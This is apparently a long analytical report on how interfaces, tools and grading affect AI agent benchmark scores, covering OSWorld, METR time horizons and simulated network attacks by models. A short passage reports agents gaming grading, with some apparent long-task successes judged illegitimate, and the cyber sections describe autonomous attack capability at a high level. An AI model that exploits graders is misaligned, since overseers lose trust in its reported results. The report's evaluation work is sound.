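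Applying the first section's formula to these rates gives rough estimates for longer jobs. On jobs with five components, GPT-5 mini would succeed about 40% of the time with the accessibility tree and 3% with pixels. Gemini 3 Flash would succeed 58% of the time with the accessibility tree and 45% with pixels.

### Clutter, sliders and speed

Most of the pages are tidy, which raises the pixel scores. Medium clutter lowered the average success rate with pixels by 14.3 points but hardly changed the rate with the accessibility tree. Tight spacing lowered the pixel score by 13.6 points and the tree score by 4.5. GPT-5.4 scored 86.1% with pixels and 81.6% with the tree on uncluttered pages, but 72.6% and 82.3% on pages with medium clutter. So GPT-5.4 has no overall gap between pixels and the tree on this set of pages, but it would probably have one on a crowded company portal.

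Some components remained hard with every interface. Resizing a table column takes a person fewer than two actions on average, but agents managed it 24.4% of the time. Their success rate was 38.3% with dividers between two panels and 39.9% with sliders that set a range. For sliders and similar controls as a group, the average success rate was between 53% and 57% whether agents used the tree, the marks or the pixels. An element list identifies the slider, but the agent still has to work out how far to drag it.

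In one run, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. It chose the right meter at once, but the bar was only about 100 pixels wide. Its ever smaller drags moved the value from 15% to about 28% before it ran out of steps. Agents usually understood the instructions for sliders and meters, so more reasoning would not obviously have helped.

A richer interface can also prevent an agent from performing some actions. On tasks that require dragging, such as moving a card across a project board, the models averaged 72% with the accessibility tree, 57% with pixels, and about 30% with Browser-Use, which acts through the page's code and can't reproduce a real drag across the screen. On text and code editors, where precise selection matters more, Browser-Use was the best of the four by a wide margin.

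Agents were also slower than people. Even the fastest setups took about 14 seconds on the tasks they solved, nearly four times as long as a person, and GPT-5 mini with pixels took 72 seconds, or 21.5 times as long. GPT-5.4 completed 83.8% of the tasks with pixels, but only 48.1% in as few actions as the person had used.

Guan and colleagues also made a harder set of 912 tasks, on which Gemini 3 Flash fell from 85.4% to 60.9% with pixels. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pixel score, 65.4%. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and the two GPT minis show how fast a gap can close, so the comparison is better evidence of how gaps vary than of their current size.

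### A test of the screen that agents can partly avoid

OSWorld is the best-known benchmark for computer use. The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released it in 2024. An agent gets a task, such as adding page numbers to a document, on a computer running Ubuntu Linux. In the standard setup, it sees the screen and acts by moving the mouse and pressing keys. The usual version has 361 tasks, and a person can do most of them in fewer than ten actions.

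A program grades each task by checking the computer's final state, regardless of how the agent reached it. This is fair to agents that find an unexpected route, but it also means an agent can succeed without using the screen much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed every task and found that about 15% need only a terminal, where users type text commands. In a further 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs.

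In one task, for example, the agent has to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program. An agent has to look at the screen to find out which file is open, but can then edit it with a few lines of Python. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 work this way, installing two Python packages for handling tables even though its harness included no tool for running code. The reviewers didn't measure how often agents do this.

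A score on OSWorld can therefore rise without any improvement in using the screen. Suppose an agent solves half of the 45% of tasks that a program can largely handle, and half of the rest. If a new version solves 90% of the first group and still half of the second, its score rises from 50% to 68%. A reader who took OSWorld as a test of mouse and keyboard use would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved at it.

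The test has also changed. In July 2025, the OSWorld team released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, with most of the instructions revised, and the team had changed about another tenth by the time of Epoch AI's review. If the old errors made tasks harder or impossible, fixing them also raises scores. Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks.

Some of these errors turn successes into failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 57 OSWorld runs that the benchmark had graded as failures. Ten of those verdicts were wrong. In eight cases, the agent had met the goal in a way that the checking program rejected. The other two tasks were impossible, including one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. Such errors matter most when scores are high, because they may then account for much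 of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

### Adding tools to the same tasks

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) deliberately gave models 158 structured tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. An agent could choose at each step between a tool and an ordinary click or key press. For example, it could install an extension in a code editor with one tool call instead of at least four actions on the screen.

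They ran each model on the same tasks with and without the tools, and averaged three runs. These are some of the success rates, in per cent.

| Model | Step limit | Screen only | Screen and tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 13.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 15 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 12.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 50 | 12.8 | 25.2 | 12.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
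| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | 40.1 | 43.3 | 3.2 |

As in ComponentBench, the models that were worst at using the screen gained most. o3 did better with tools and 15 steps than with 50 steps and no tools, while the reverse was true of Claude 4 Sonnet. Nearly all of o3's gain came from the 250 tasks for which reviewers judged at least one tool useful. At 15 steps, tools raised its score from 8.5% to 25.4% on those tasks and from 7.8% to 9.1% on the rest.

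These gains are hard to generalize to other settings because some of the tools came from solutions to OSWorld's own tasks. Jia and colleagues had o3 write code to solve the tasks, kept the 72 solutions that worked and wrapped them as tools. They added 192 tools from existing collections. Reviewers then removed duplicates and any tool that fitted only a single task, which left 158. This filter helps, but an agent would probably still gain less from tools written by someone who hadn't seen the tasks.

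The harness also showed models only the tools relevant to the program in use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose from all 158 tools, its score fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Even with the short list, models often failed to use the tools well. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of them, both chose correctly whether to use a tool and completed the task in only 36.3% of cases.

*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with Android phones. Its harness lets an agent run commands on the phone, use tools such as email and web search on a linked computer, or hand screen work to a second model. The paper compared Seed2.0-Pro working directly on the phone with Seed2.0-Pro as both the agent and the second model in the harness. The table shows how many tasks it completed, calculated from the published percentages.

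| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Model alone | With PhoneHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone settings and functions | 30 | 25 | 29 |
| Screen work in one app | 30 | 23 | 19 |
| Work that tools can assist | 35 | 10 | 26 |
| Work across several apps | 29 | 19 | 19 |
| All | 124 | 77 | 93 |

The overall score rose from 62.1% to 75.0% because the model did better on work that tools can assist, such as making a chart or emailing a document. Some of those tools run on a computer that an ordinary phone user may not have connected. The model completed four fewer of the 30 tasks that depended mainly on the phone's screen, so the higher score does not reflect better use of the screen. The extra layer may have caused this drop, because the first model has to describe the screen work to the second and can leave something out. With so few tasks, chance may also explain part of the drop.

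### When commands make agents worse

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that commands do not always raise scores, based on 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs. The screen agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. The command-line agents could change things only through a fixed set of commands for each program, and could not write their own scripts to edit the files. Both kinds had the same goals, starting points and grading.

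GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen and 24.3% through commands. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55.9% and 24.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.1% and 25.2%. The best command-line agent used a newer model, GPT-5.5, and reached 48.2%.

The main problem was the commands, which together could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the grading programs checked. If no command exists for setting a slide's background, an agent limited to commands can't set it, however capable the model. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, the GPT-5.5 agent's score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the grading programs to identify what was missing, so 69.3% is an upper limit for this agent, not a prediction. Still, it shows that the same model can look much worse or much better than a screen agent depending on how complete its commands are.

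The choice of tasks matters just as much. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares phone agents on 45 tasks chosen to favour commands, such as filtering a long list by several conditions. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent and needed about half as many steps. Even on these tasks, the best command-line agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, completed only 68.9%.

### OSWorld scores in 2026

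In its official results, the OSWorld team records whether each agent had an accessibility tree and whether it could run code as a separate kind of action. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces these results as of 7 August. Without either, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which could run code, had the highest score, 90.2%. When the verified list began in July 2025, the best model without either was Claude 4 Sonnet, at 43.9%.

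Epoch AI's percentages give a rough idea of how much of this progress involves the screen. If programs can largely handle 45% of the tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet could in principle have earned its entire 43.9% on those. Even if Claude Fable 5 solved every one of them, it must also have solved about three-quarters of the rest to reach 86.0%. That estimate would be too high if newer models can script tasks that the reviewers thought needed the screen, but it is still good evidence that the best models now use ordinary desktop applications well.

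Permission to run code seems to matter less than the rest of the harness. In the official results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.1% in a harness without code, and 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3% in three harnesses with it (each with a single attempt per task). Scores under the same label can therefore differ by 10 points. Many published tables omit even the label. R&D World (2026) lists OSWorld-Verified scores for five models from their developers' documents without naming the harness for any of them, although it does name the harness for one score on a terminal benchmark.

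An agent without a separate action for running code can still open a terminal window on the screen and type into it. Such shortcuts were common in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the XLANG Lab's successor to the original OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and are meant mainly to test work through the graphical interface. The agents saw screenshots, and the Claude models acted through a computer-control tool. Yet terminal commands made up 24.7% of the agents' actions, nearly as many as clicks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the screen.

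GPT-5.5's approach worked well when a program had structured data to edit, but less well when a requirement appeared only on screen during the task. Opus 4.7 kept track of these requirements more reliably. An agent that edits the file behind a form may never see a warning that the form would have displayed.

At launch, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. Most failures came from forgetting requirements, missing messages that arrived during the work, guessing when the agent should have asked the user, and not checking the result, rather than from clicking or coding. Neither an element list nor a terminal removes these problems, so the interface gap could be smaller on such long jobs than on short ones. Nobody has yet measured the gap by running one model on the whole set with and without the terminal.

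Scores have risen since then, but they are hard to compare. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 41.7% on 1 September. Steel.dev, which tracks results on the benchmark, says Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run. The best result Steel.dev lists is 32.0%, for Muse Spark 1.3. Interfaces also differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent shell commands alongside mouse and keyboard, whereas the main official entries typically use only the screen.

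### Real computers have terminals too

Defenders of high scores can fairly object that terminals are a normal part of real computers. Many programs accept commands, and a company has no reason to make an agent click through a spreadsheet 400 times. On this view, a score with the terminal blocked is the misleading one, because no sensible employer would impose that restriction.

The objection is stronger here than in the earlier cases because an office computer does store its documents as files, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar house has no list of places to go and a Minecraft player can't see through rock. Agents can also increasingly build an interface where one is missing. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, had a coding agent prepare 16 desktop programs for other agents. The coding agent found the commands that a program already had, wrapped its scripting functions, and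 wrote new commands where those fell short. The 3D program Blender, for instance, can run Python from the command line. The researchers then trained a small open model to combine commands with the screen. On OSWorld, the model scored 16.8 points higher than with the screen alone and used 57% fewer steps.

The objection holds when the target setting is a programmer's workstation, a server, or a machine for data analysis where the agent may install software. The terminal is part of the job there, so a score that includes it is the right one to use. The same goes for published functions, as in the calendar example.

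It fails where the agent has no permission to use such tools. Many employers block the terminal and software installation on staff computers. An agent working through a remote desktop may receive only a picture of the screen, with no files or element list. Even a capable agent can't program its way around these limits without breaking its employer's rules, so the score with pixels is the relevant one in these settings.

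It also fails where commands exist but cover too little of the program, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes many of its programs as impractical to operate from a terminal alone, and had to exclude them before comparing screen agents with a command-line agent. Screen agents still completed more of the 343 remaining tasks, although the command-line agent was much faster. *ClawGUI* (2026) therefore uses commands where a program supports them and the screen everywhere else.

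Users may also want an agent to work on the screen because, as *ClawGUI* notes, people can't watch or step in when it works through commands. Someone who lets an agent handle their bank account may prefer to see each form before the agent submits it. For that user, a high score earned with scripts is weak evidence of how well the agent would serve them.

Browsers produce an accessibility tree for almost any page, so an element list is available far more often than a command line, but its quality depends on whoever built the page. ComponentBench uses popular component libraries and standard patterns for accessible design, so its lists are probably better than those of many real sites. Even there, success with dividers between panels depended on whether the list showed the divider as a control. On a site where half the buttons have no name, an agent that relies on the list may do worse than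 one that looks at the screen.

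## Time horizons measured through a text terminal

An agent that works only in a terminal never has to read a screen or click a button. The most widely quoted estimate of how much AI agents can do alone, the 50% time horizon, comes from tests in which agents work this way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

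The unit makes very different models comparable. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

### Tasks without a mouse

The original suite has 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, take people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script that converts data between formats takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run 30 times as fast takes eight hours. To get these times, METR had professionals attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. On the longer tasks, the professionals worked in the same environment as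 the agents.

An agent acts mainly by running Python code and Bash commands. It receives the output as text, including any error message, and writes its next command. Kwa and colleagues favoured text because models handle it better than images. No task in the suite requires a mouse.

The suite therefore leaves out grounding, motor control and nearly all visual perception. Timing hardly matters either, because the environment seldom changes unless the agent acts. Agents still have to recover from errors, which newer models do much better. In the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, repeating the same unsuccessful action caused 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 2 of o1's 32.

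Bash commands don't debug a program for the agent, whereas "find an apple" carried out most of the task for the simulated robots. Programmers use the same Bash commands at work, so the interface does little to inflate the time horizon as an estimate of programming ability. The horizon is inflated if a reader takes it as the length of any job that an agent could do on a computer.

### From a horizon to a success rate

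METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$\text{success} = \text{logistic}\left(\beta \times \log_2 \frac{h}{t}\right), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the success rate is 50%. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

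For a 10-minute task and a model with a 100-minute horizon, the ratio of horizon to task length is 10. Its base-2 logarithm is 3.32, multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.99, and the logistic function turns that into a success rate of 88%. For a model with a 2-minute horizon on the same task, the ratio is 0.2, the logarithm is −2.32, and the success rate is 20%.

| Model's horizon | 1-minute task | 10-minute task | 100-minute task |
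|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 65% | 20% | 3% |

The same formula explains why horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. To reach an 80% success rate, the task length must be halved 2.3 times from the 50% horizon, to about a fifth. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

If the risk of failure per minute were constant, as in the first section's simple model, the two success rates on the 10-minute task would be 93% and 3%. The logistic curve is flatter, probably because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

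The curve is least reliable in the range of the worked example. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI was nearly the same for tasks that take humans anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes. A model with a 2-minute horizon on these tasks should therefore complete 10-minute ones at a rate much closer to 50% than to 20%. The finding also means that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is far easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

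### Computer use two years behind

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the formula to nine benchmarks from several fields, mostly using published scores. It puts the horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions at roughly 50 to 200 minutes, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena, two benchmarks of computer use, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, which put them about two years behind. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, which is consistent with that gap.

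METR suggests poor tools as one possible reason for the short horizons. OSWorld provides some evidence for this, attributing 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also very short on WebArena, which supplies the structure of each web page as text, so inaccurate clicks are a poor explanation for failures there.

Converting the interface gaps in the previous section into changes in time horizon gives a rough check. If β is 0.6, the tools that Jia and colleagues added to OSWorld lengthened Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon about fourfold and Claude 4 Sonnet's by a factor of 1.3. The largest gap in ComponentBench, GPT-5 mini's 34 points between the accessibility tree and pixels, corresponds to a factor of about seven. These conversions assume that each benchmark's tasks are equally long and that β is the same as on METR's tasks. The extra tools also fell well short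 of turning desktop tasks into terminal tasks. Even so, the factors are far below 40.

Part of the remaining difference may come from how METR timed people, since time horizons depend on how long people take to do the tasks. For OSWorld, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations, with a correction for tasks that people failed. For its own tasks, it timed contractors who were new to the problem. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, these contractors spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

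The method used to time human work can matter a great deal. In the SWE-bench Verified programming benchmark, annotators judged that some fixes would take an engineer who knew the code less than 15 minutes, which Kwa and colleagues converted to 3.9 minutes. Contractors averaged 33 minutes on four of these fixes, about eight times as long. If a similar factor applied to OSWorld, multiplying it by a fourfold interface effect would give a factor of 32, close to the bottom of METR's range. This calculation is only suggestive, because the factor of eight comes from four programming tasks.

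METR also warns that the computer-use estimates are noisy. It had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume a β of 0.6, which greatly affects the estimate. If a model scores 20% on tasks that all take five minutes, its horizon is one minute with a β of 0.6, but 12 seconds with a β of 0.3 and nearly two minutes with a β of 1.

The tasks differ in subject as well as interface, and developers may have trained their models much more heavily on code than on office software. A clean test would give the same model the same jobs through a terminal and through a graphical interface, and time the same people on both. Without such a test, the evidence supports a modest effect from the interface, a factor in the single digits for most models. The rest of the gap would come from differences in the tasks, the training and how people were timed. Grading is an unlikely cause, because programs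 check the results in both fields.

In a January 2026 METR note on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors repeated the range of 40 to 100 and named poor perception as one cause. The note also gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The best screen-only score on OSWorld had risen from 43.9% at the time of the comparison to 86.0% by August 2026. Under the formula, that is an elevenfold increase in the time horizon, or a doubling about every four months. At that rate, the horizon for computer use has grown about as fast as the one for software, and the gap between them has not obviously narrowed. The estimate is rough because the test changed over the period and agents can complete some of its tasks with scripts.

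### Messy tasks

Real work often comes with vague goals, no quick way to check an answer, and mistakes that nobody can undo. Kwa and colleagues call this messiness. They rated their longer tasks on 16 such features, including whether the situation was novel, the environment changed by itself, or the agent had to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

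Each additional messiness feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. If that trend extended to a research paper, messiness would lower the success rate by at least 47 points compared with the average task. The trend may not hold so far outside the data, but the suite clearly contains little of the work for which messiness matters most.

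However, success rates on tasks under an hour rose as much for the messier tasks as for the tidier ones, by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues caution that they chose messiness features they expected would be hard for the models of the time, so the penalty may not apply to later models.

The researchers' intuitions about what makes a task hard were sometimes wrong. In one task, the agent had to find a fact in "the AR report", somewhere in a collection of files. The researchers made a messier version by giving the files meaningless names and not naming the report in the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file called it the "ARA report", and guessed. When the instructions didn't include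 the phrase, o1 searched more widely.

### Work that passes the tests

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic grading with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task through a basic text interface, without seeing the maintainers' tests. One task was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that it never splits an emoji.

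The agent's work passed the tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 submissions by hand, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing submission, a third of the time the original job took.

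The agent used the same interface for the work that passed and the work that reviewers rejected, so the interface cannot explain the difference. Automatic grading counted only working code, which is one part of the job. However, both projects have unusually strict standards, and four submissions is a very small sample. If reviewers accepted half of all passing work, they would still reject four in a row about 6% of the time.

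The usual rejection rate for changes that pass tests may be closer to half. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. If that held for tasks of every length, even an agent that passed every test would produce acceptable work only half the time. Its 50% horizon for acceptable work would be close to zero, although it could still save its users a lot of time.

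Agents also sometimes pass by exploiting the grading. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR now has people check suspicious runs and correct the scores.

### What maintainers know

People who know a project work much faster than people who don't. When METR tested this with small jobs from one of its own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The contractors lacked context that the task descriptions left out, such as how the project's parts fit together and which tools it uses.

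One task was to write simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer did it in under five minutes, and a contractor took 93. All eight of o1's attempts failed, though it had a time horizon of 39 minutes at that point. By the formula, a model with that horizon should succeed 86% of the time on a five-minute task and 32% of the time on a 93-minute one.

Across all the jobs, the contractors' times predicted the models' results reasonably well, but the maintainers' times did not. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new freelancer does in two hours than to what an employee who knows the code does. As with grading, the terminal was available throughout, so a better interface would not remove this difference.

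### Horizons in 2026

The longest measured time horizons are now near the limit of what the tasks can measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, was 4 hours 49 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

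The estimated growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about the human completion times to METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

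METR has tried repeatedly to correct misreadings of the figure. It does not measure how long an agent can work unsupervised, since agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any eight-hour job, because METR's test tasks come from a few fields, need little context and have clear criteria for success. Users also can't safely delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. According to METR's January note, its task suite is far too small to measure horizons at 99% reliability.

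*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Models can design evaluations entirely in text, so poor vision or clumsy clicking is unlikely to explain the failure.

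### The critics

One criticism is that developers could raise the horizon without making their models more capable in general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered most for the best models at the time. It adds that most were security puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which AI companies deliberately train for, so one or two more successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. METR has since added longer tasks, but it concedes in its January note that developers can train on anything a program can grade.

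*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from real work inside AI companies. Naam extrapolates METR's chart to newer models using a general index of benchmark scores and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for research work at OpenAI. When he compares the same models in both settings, the ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

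These ratios are nearly as large as the one between software and computer use, but a graphical interface is not the obvious cause here, because the data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) concern coding agents, which work mainly through code and commands. Their results still varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

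The comparison has weaknesses. METR never measured the 26.7 hours, which is well beyond the point where it calls its own measurements unreliable. Naam also acknowledges that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Even a few such tasks would greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs 94% success on the others to reach 80% overall. By METR's formula, its 80% horizon would then be about 25 times shorter than its 50% horizon on the possible tasks, instead of five times. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

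The agents look much better at a 50% success rate. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which puts their 50% horizon on that work at roughly two or three hours. That is far shorter than an extrapolation of METR's chart would give, but many times longer than 12 minutes.

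## Simulated network attacks with and without a purpose-built toolkit

Most hacking tests also have agents work through a text terminal. An attack on a company network is a long chain of smaller tasks. The attacker has to get into one machine, learn what it can reach from there, and continue until it gets to the machine that holds the valuable data. Companies hire "red teams" to attack their networks this way and find the weak points before real attackers do. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) tested whether language models could do this work alone, and found that their success depended almost entirely on whether a layer of software stood between the model and the terminal.

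### From intention to command

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic developed Incalmo, a software layer between the model and the network it attacks. Usually, the model writes each command itself and reads the raw output. With Incalmo, it chooses from five broad tasks, such as surveying a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs turn the choice into working commands. Incalmo also keeps a structured record of findings from the attack and works out which routes might lead to a given machine.

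Each of these tasks is a high-level action, and the layer that carries it out supplies expertise as well as labour. A single request to take over a machine covers both finding its weakness and exploiting it, and Anthropic notes that the model doesn't need to know how to do either. The "find an apple" action handled the searching and walking for the simulated robots, but it didn't supply expertise, because GPT-4o already knew what an apple was.

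### Ten networks, then forty

The first results cover six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One network reproduced the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which attackers took data from 48 databases. The models received a description of Incalmo, the scenario and the goal, and then worked alone. Anthropic reports that the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without Incalmo, no model completed an attack on any network, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted any data, a single file.

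Singer and colleagues later expanded the test to 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines, and counted an attack as successful if it captured at least one key machine or piece of data. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo, but on three with a terminal and a prompt written with the help of a security expert. The gap of 85 percentage points is wider than any in the desktop tests. Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

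The gap reflects the effect of the layer as a whole, but other results help explain it. In the terminal-only system's logs, Singer and colleagues found that 47% to 90% of what it tried, depending on the model and network, was irrelevant to a successful attack. It also got many of the relevant tasks wrong. In the first section's formula, both p(plan) and q were low. Incalmo probably raised both, since choosing from only five tasks limits irrelevant work.

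Singer and colleagues also tried replacing Incalmo's conventional programs with language-model agents, but these executed the tasks badly, so the models of the time lacked the necessary skill even when the layer had broken the job into pieces. A library of ready-made actions was not enough either. An established attack tool with more than 1,000 such actions, but no language model to choose between them, made little progress on the ten networks where they tested it.

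With the Incalmo layer, even the small Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded on most networks. The layer therefore mattered more than model size, and scores obtained with it are weak evidence of which model would be the first to succeed without it.

Nobody defended these networks, and the attacks used only vulnerabilities that were already public. Anthropic says that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks. Some of the 85 points may reflect a good fit between the toolkit and the test. The tools that Jia and colleagues derived from OSWorld's tasks raise the same doubt.

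### The Equifax network without the toolkit

In January 2026, Anthropic reran the Equifax simulation with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving it only a terminal and standard security tools. With the same tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never found the target network. It searched the machine it started on, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 immediately identified the network's weak point, wrote the code to exploit it and took data in 2 of 5 trials.

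With only five trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The successful run that Anthropic describes reached at least two of the databases, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Incalmo had taken the data from all 48. The network was also unusually easy to recognise, because people have been writing about this vulnerability since 2017. The model could therefore draw on its training, much as Claude Fable 5 could identify the next errand in Pokémon before it came up in the game. Without the toolkit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in the follow-up.

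Anthropic suggests that the older model already had the strategic reasoning for the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. This probably overstates the older model's strategic reasoning, because some of the strategy came from the Incalmo layer, which gave the model a short list of sensible tasks and could suggest routes through the network.

### Ranges without defenders

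The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs its own simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with an average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

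A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. The table also includes Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI reported on in December.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
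| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

If every step of The Last Ones were equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would mean about 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing 6 times in 10 would mean about 98.4%. With ten attempts per version, luck could explain that difference. Luck is a less likely explanation for the newer version also finishing Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which no model had completed before.

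Models' execution improved quickly on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. With a fixed limit on the amount of text a model could process, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. Under the same limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. AISI says these results understate what the models can do because of the limit and its simple harness.

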